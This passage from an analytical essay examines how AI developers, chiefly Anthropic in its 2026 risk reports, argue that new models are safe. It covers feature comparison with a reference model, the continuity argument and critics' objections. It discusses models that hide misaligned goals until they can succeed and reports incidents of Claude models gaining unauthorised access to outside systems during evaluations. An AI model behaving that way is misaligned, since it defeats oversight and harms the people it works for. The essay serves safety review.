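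How much the separate evidence adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the comparison. In the earlier illustration, 2% of upgrades are worrying, and the comparison leaves no remainder in 30% of those and 90% of benign ones. Suppose behavioural tests come out clean for 40% of worrying upgrades and 95% of benign ones. If the two methods fail independently, clean results from both lower the probability of a worrying change to about 0.3%. But if every worrying upgrade that the comparison misses also passes the tests, the probability stays at about 0.7%, roughly what it was without the tests. That could happen if the worrying tendency needs a rare trigger that appears in neither the comparison text nor the test prompts.

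### When the remainder is too large

If the remainder exceeds the limit, the developer shouldn't raise the limit or accept weaker explanations. It has three better options.

The developer can compare the successor with a nearer reference model. In the invented example, a comparison with the checkpoint between the code-reading stage and RL would leave only about 180 latents to explain. The developer would then have to establish that the checkpoint is acceptable by testing it fully and preferably using it for a while, because being close to the old reference model isn't enough.

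It helps to decide in advance how similar a later model must be to the earlier one for the argument to cover it. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report did this by setting conditions that a later model had to meet to be covered. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and expected the same of other models within the report's scope.

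The developer can also narrow the deployment. Because Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, its April update could leave out the risk pathways that depend on outside use. The restriction did much less to reduce risks inside the company, where staff used the model heavily as an autonomous agent. The model could not change access permissions, but it could have taken most of the harmful actions that the update considers. Limiting the number of users reduces some kinds of risk, but an unexplained feature can do as much damage in one powerful deployment as in many weak ones.

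A more recent case is an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company has no current plans to release it externally. This may not be a safety measure, since the model could be specialised for internal work. Anthropic took a clearer precaution by first using the model in a limited way internally, in places with better controls.

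If neither option is enough, the developer has to use an inability, control or trustworthiness argument instead of the comparison. Anthropic's risk reports combine all three, and their trustworthiness argument is based partly on experience with earlier models.

### How Anthropic discounted its record with earlier models

Anthropic calls this a continuity argument. It concerns "coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations and may try to hide. The argument has three steps:

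1. If any earlier model had pursued such goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs.
2. It has seen none, so its way of developing models tends to produce models without such goals.
3. The new model is similar enough to the earlier ones for this to apply to it too.

The argument rests on how earlier models behaved, not on a comparison of features, although it resembles a diff-based argument. Interpretability only adds further reassurance, based on what Anthropic describes as a limited amount of work on recent models.

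In February, Anthropic used the argument in nearly its strongest form, judging Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that dangerous coherent goals were very unlikely. It also warned that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all future models would be safe. The argument applies only when an earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and has shown no significant warning signs in use despite an active search for them.

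The condition about capability was harder to meet for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the model scored roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, which had come out only two months before. Earlier models had taken about six months to gain that much. In section 5.1.2 of the April update, Anthropic therefore gave the continuity argument "less overall weight" than before, but still counted it as some evidence because, in Anthropic's view, it held for the aspects of development that matter most for alignment.

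A simple calculation shows what such a discount does. Let $s$ be the probability that whatever kept the earlier models safe carried over to the new one. Then

$$P(\text{misaligned}) = s\,p_{\text{same}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

where $p_{\text{same}}$ is the probability of dangerous goals if it carried over and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability if it did not. Suppose these are 0.5% and 10%. If $s$ is 95%, the result is about 1%. If a larger capability gap lowers $s$ to 70%, the result is about 3.4%. That is more than three times as high, but still well below the 10% that would apply with no continuity at all. So it is reasonable to discount the argument without dropping it.

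These numbers are invented, and section 5.1.2 gives none. Outsiders also can't check the discount, because Anthropic redacted part of the reasoning to protect intellectual property. Readers can't tell which aspects of development stayed the same, or how closely they matched.

Anthropic discounts a second piece of evidence in the same section. It had deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But those experiments used models up to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limits its confidence that the findings still apply.

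Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic now uses the record of earlier models as one of four lines of evidence that it has not missed severe, widespread misalignment in the new ones. It says that this record makes such misalignment "unlikely". Two of the other lines of evidence concern its attempts to train misaligned models and the training of the new models themselves, and Anthropic says that each of these makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

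| Report | Main models | Experience with earlier models | Overall misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Makes dangerous coherent goals very unlikely | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Less weight than before, but some | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Makes unknown severe, widespread misalignment unlikely | Low |

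According to Anthropic, the higher rating in August came mainly from increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than from a capability gap. Model 2 was a much smaller step than Mythos Preview, only 1.5 points further up the index. However, Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Without a good measure of the gap, a developer can't know how much to discount.

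### Objections to the continuity argument

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the August version. He accepts two steps of its argument from earlier models but fears that Anthropic relies too heavily on a third.

His more general worry is that behaviour could change suddenly as models grow more capable, a limitation that Anthropic also lists. A model that understands the risk of getting caught has a reason not to try anything harmful until it is likely to succeed. It might therefore be able to do harm long before it tries to. If so, good behaviour in a series of models is little evidence of how the next one will behave.

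Even if ten earlier releases count as independent trials and none went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% per release (the 95% upper bound). So most of the argument's strength has to come from the similarity between the models, and a capability gain reduces that similarity.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice the warning signs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed some transcripts.

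The January incident matters to the continuity argument because it was already in Anthropic's logs when the company cited the lack of warning signs in February and April. Anthropic's statement that it had seen none was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared. The incident doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had coherent harmful goals, since the model had reason to think it was in a simulation.

The best reply to the worry that a model is waiting to act on hidden goals is that doing this well takes considerable skill. The model would have to keep its goals out of its written reasoning and never slip across an enormous amount of use. Anthropic thinks that Opus 4.6 and earlier models lacked the skill to do this reliably. Between models that can't hide such goals and models that hide them perfectly, there should be some that try and fail, and Anthropic has not seen any.

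After the missed incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The record is now better than when the February report relied on it, at least for this kind of failure.

Even critics tend to rely on the argument. Mowshowitz agrees that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely in the August models, assuming that Model 2 resembles other Claude models in this respect. In its 2025 review, METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's case but was reassured partly by "experience with previous models".

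The reply will not hold indefinitely, though, because it depends on the earlier models being bad at concealment. Anthropic already found Opus 4.6 significantly better than its predecessors at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Once the earlier model is good at hiding things, its clean record is weaker evidence about its successor, however small the gap between them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that several of its August claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

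A feature comparison could help with similarity, the hardest step to check. If the features behind honesty and refusal still had the same effects in the successor, that would be a reason to raise $s$. But the comparison wouldn't protect against a bad reference model. If the earlier model had a hidden problem that everyone missed, the continuity argument and the comparison would both carry the mistake over to the successor.

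### Searching for concerning features directly

A developer could also skip the earlier model and look for dangerous features in the successor itself. Roger Grosse sketched a safety case along these lines in 2024. In such an argument, a feature for deception would count against the successor whether it was old or new, so a capability gain doesn't undermine the argument the way it undermines a comparison.

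The difficulty, raised by interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, is how to find the concerning features. A developer can search for deception because it already has examples, but it has no examples of a harmful strategy that only the more capable model can devise. Automatic labels are also least reliable for concepts like that.

Comparison with an earlier model gives a partial answer, as it did with the storytelling feature in Claude Opus 4.5, but after a large capability gain it can list thousands of differences. A direct search gives a shorter list, but one that contains only what somebody thought to include.

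It makes sense to use both the direct search and the comparison. The direct search should cover the whole dictionary, including shared features, for dangers that people can already describe. The comparison can then direct the remaining effort to features that nobody has described. A developer that drops the comparison because its remainder is too large should also explain why the direct search would have caught any dangers in that remainder, because dropping the comparison only stops the problem from being reported.

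### A short list for a reviewer

- Check that the safety case names one use and one reference model, and find out what evidence made that model acceptable.
- Ask for the detection rate on planted features, with its confidence interval, and for any new feature that somebody found outside the comparison.
- Pick ten "explained" latents at random and repeat their removal tests, with experts doing the grading.
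- Look at results for two-use features by type of task.
- Find out when the developer set its limit for the remainder, and how many of the remaining latents were never active during testing.
- Try the successor on harmful requests that the reference model accepted but couldn't fulfil.
- If the case relies on the record of earlier models, ask how large the capability gap is, how much weight the record lost because of it, and who has searched the logs.
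- Check what outside reviewers saw. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal August report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.
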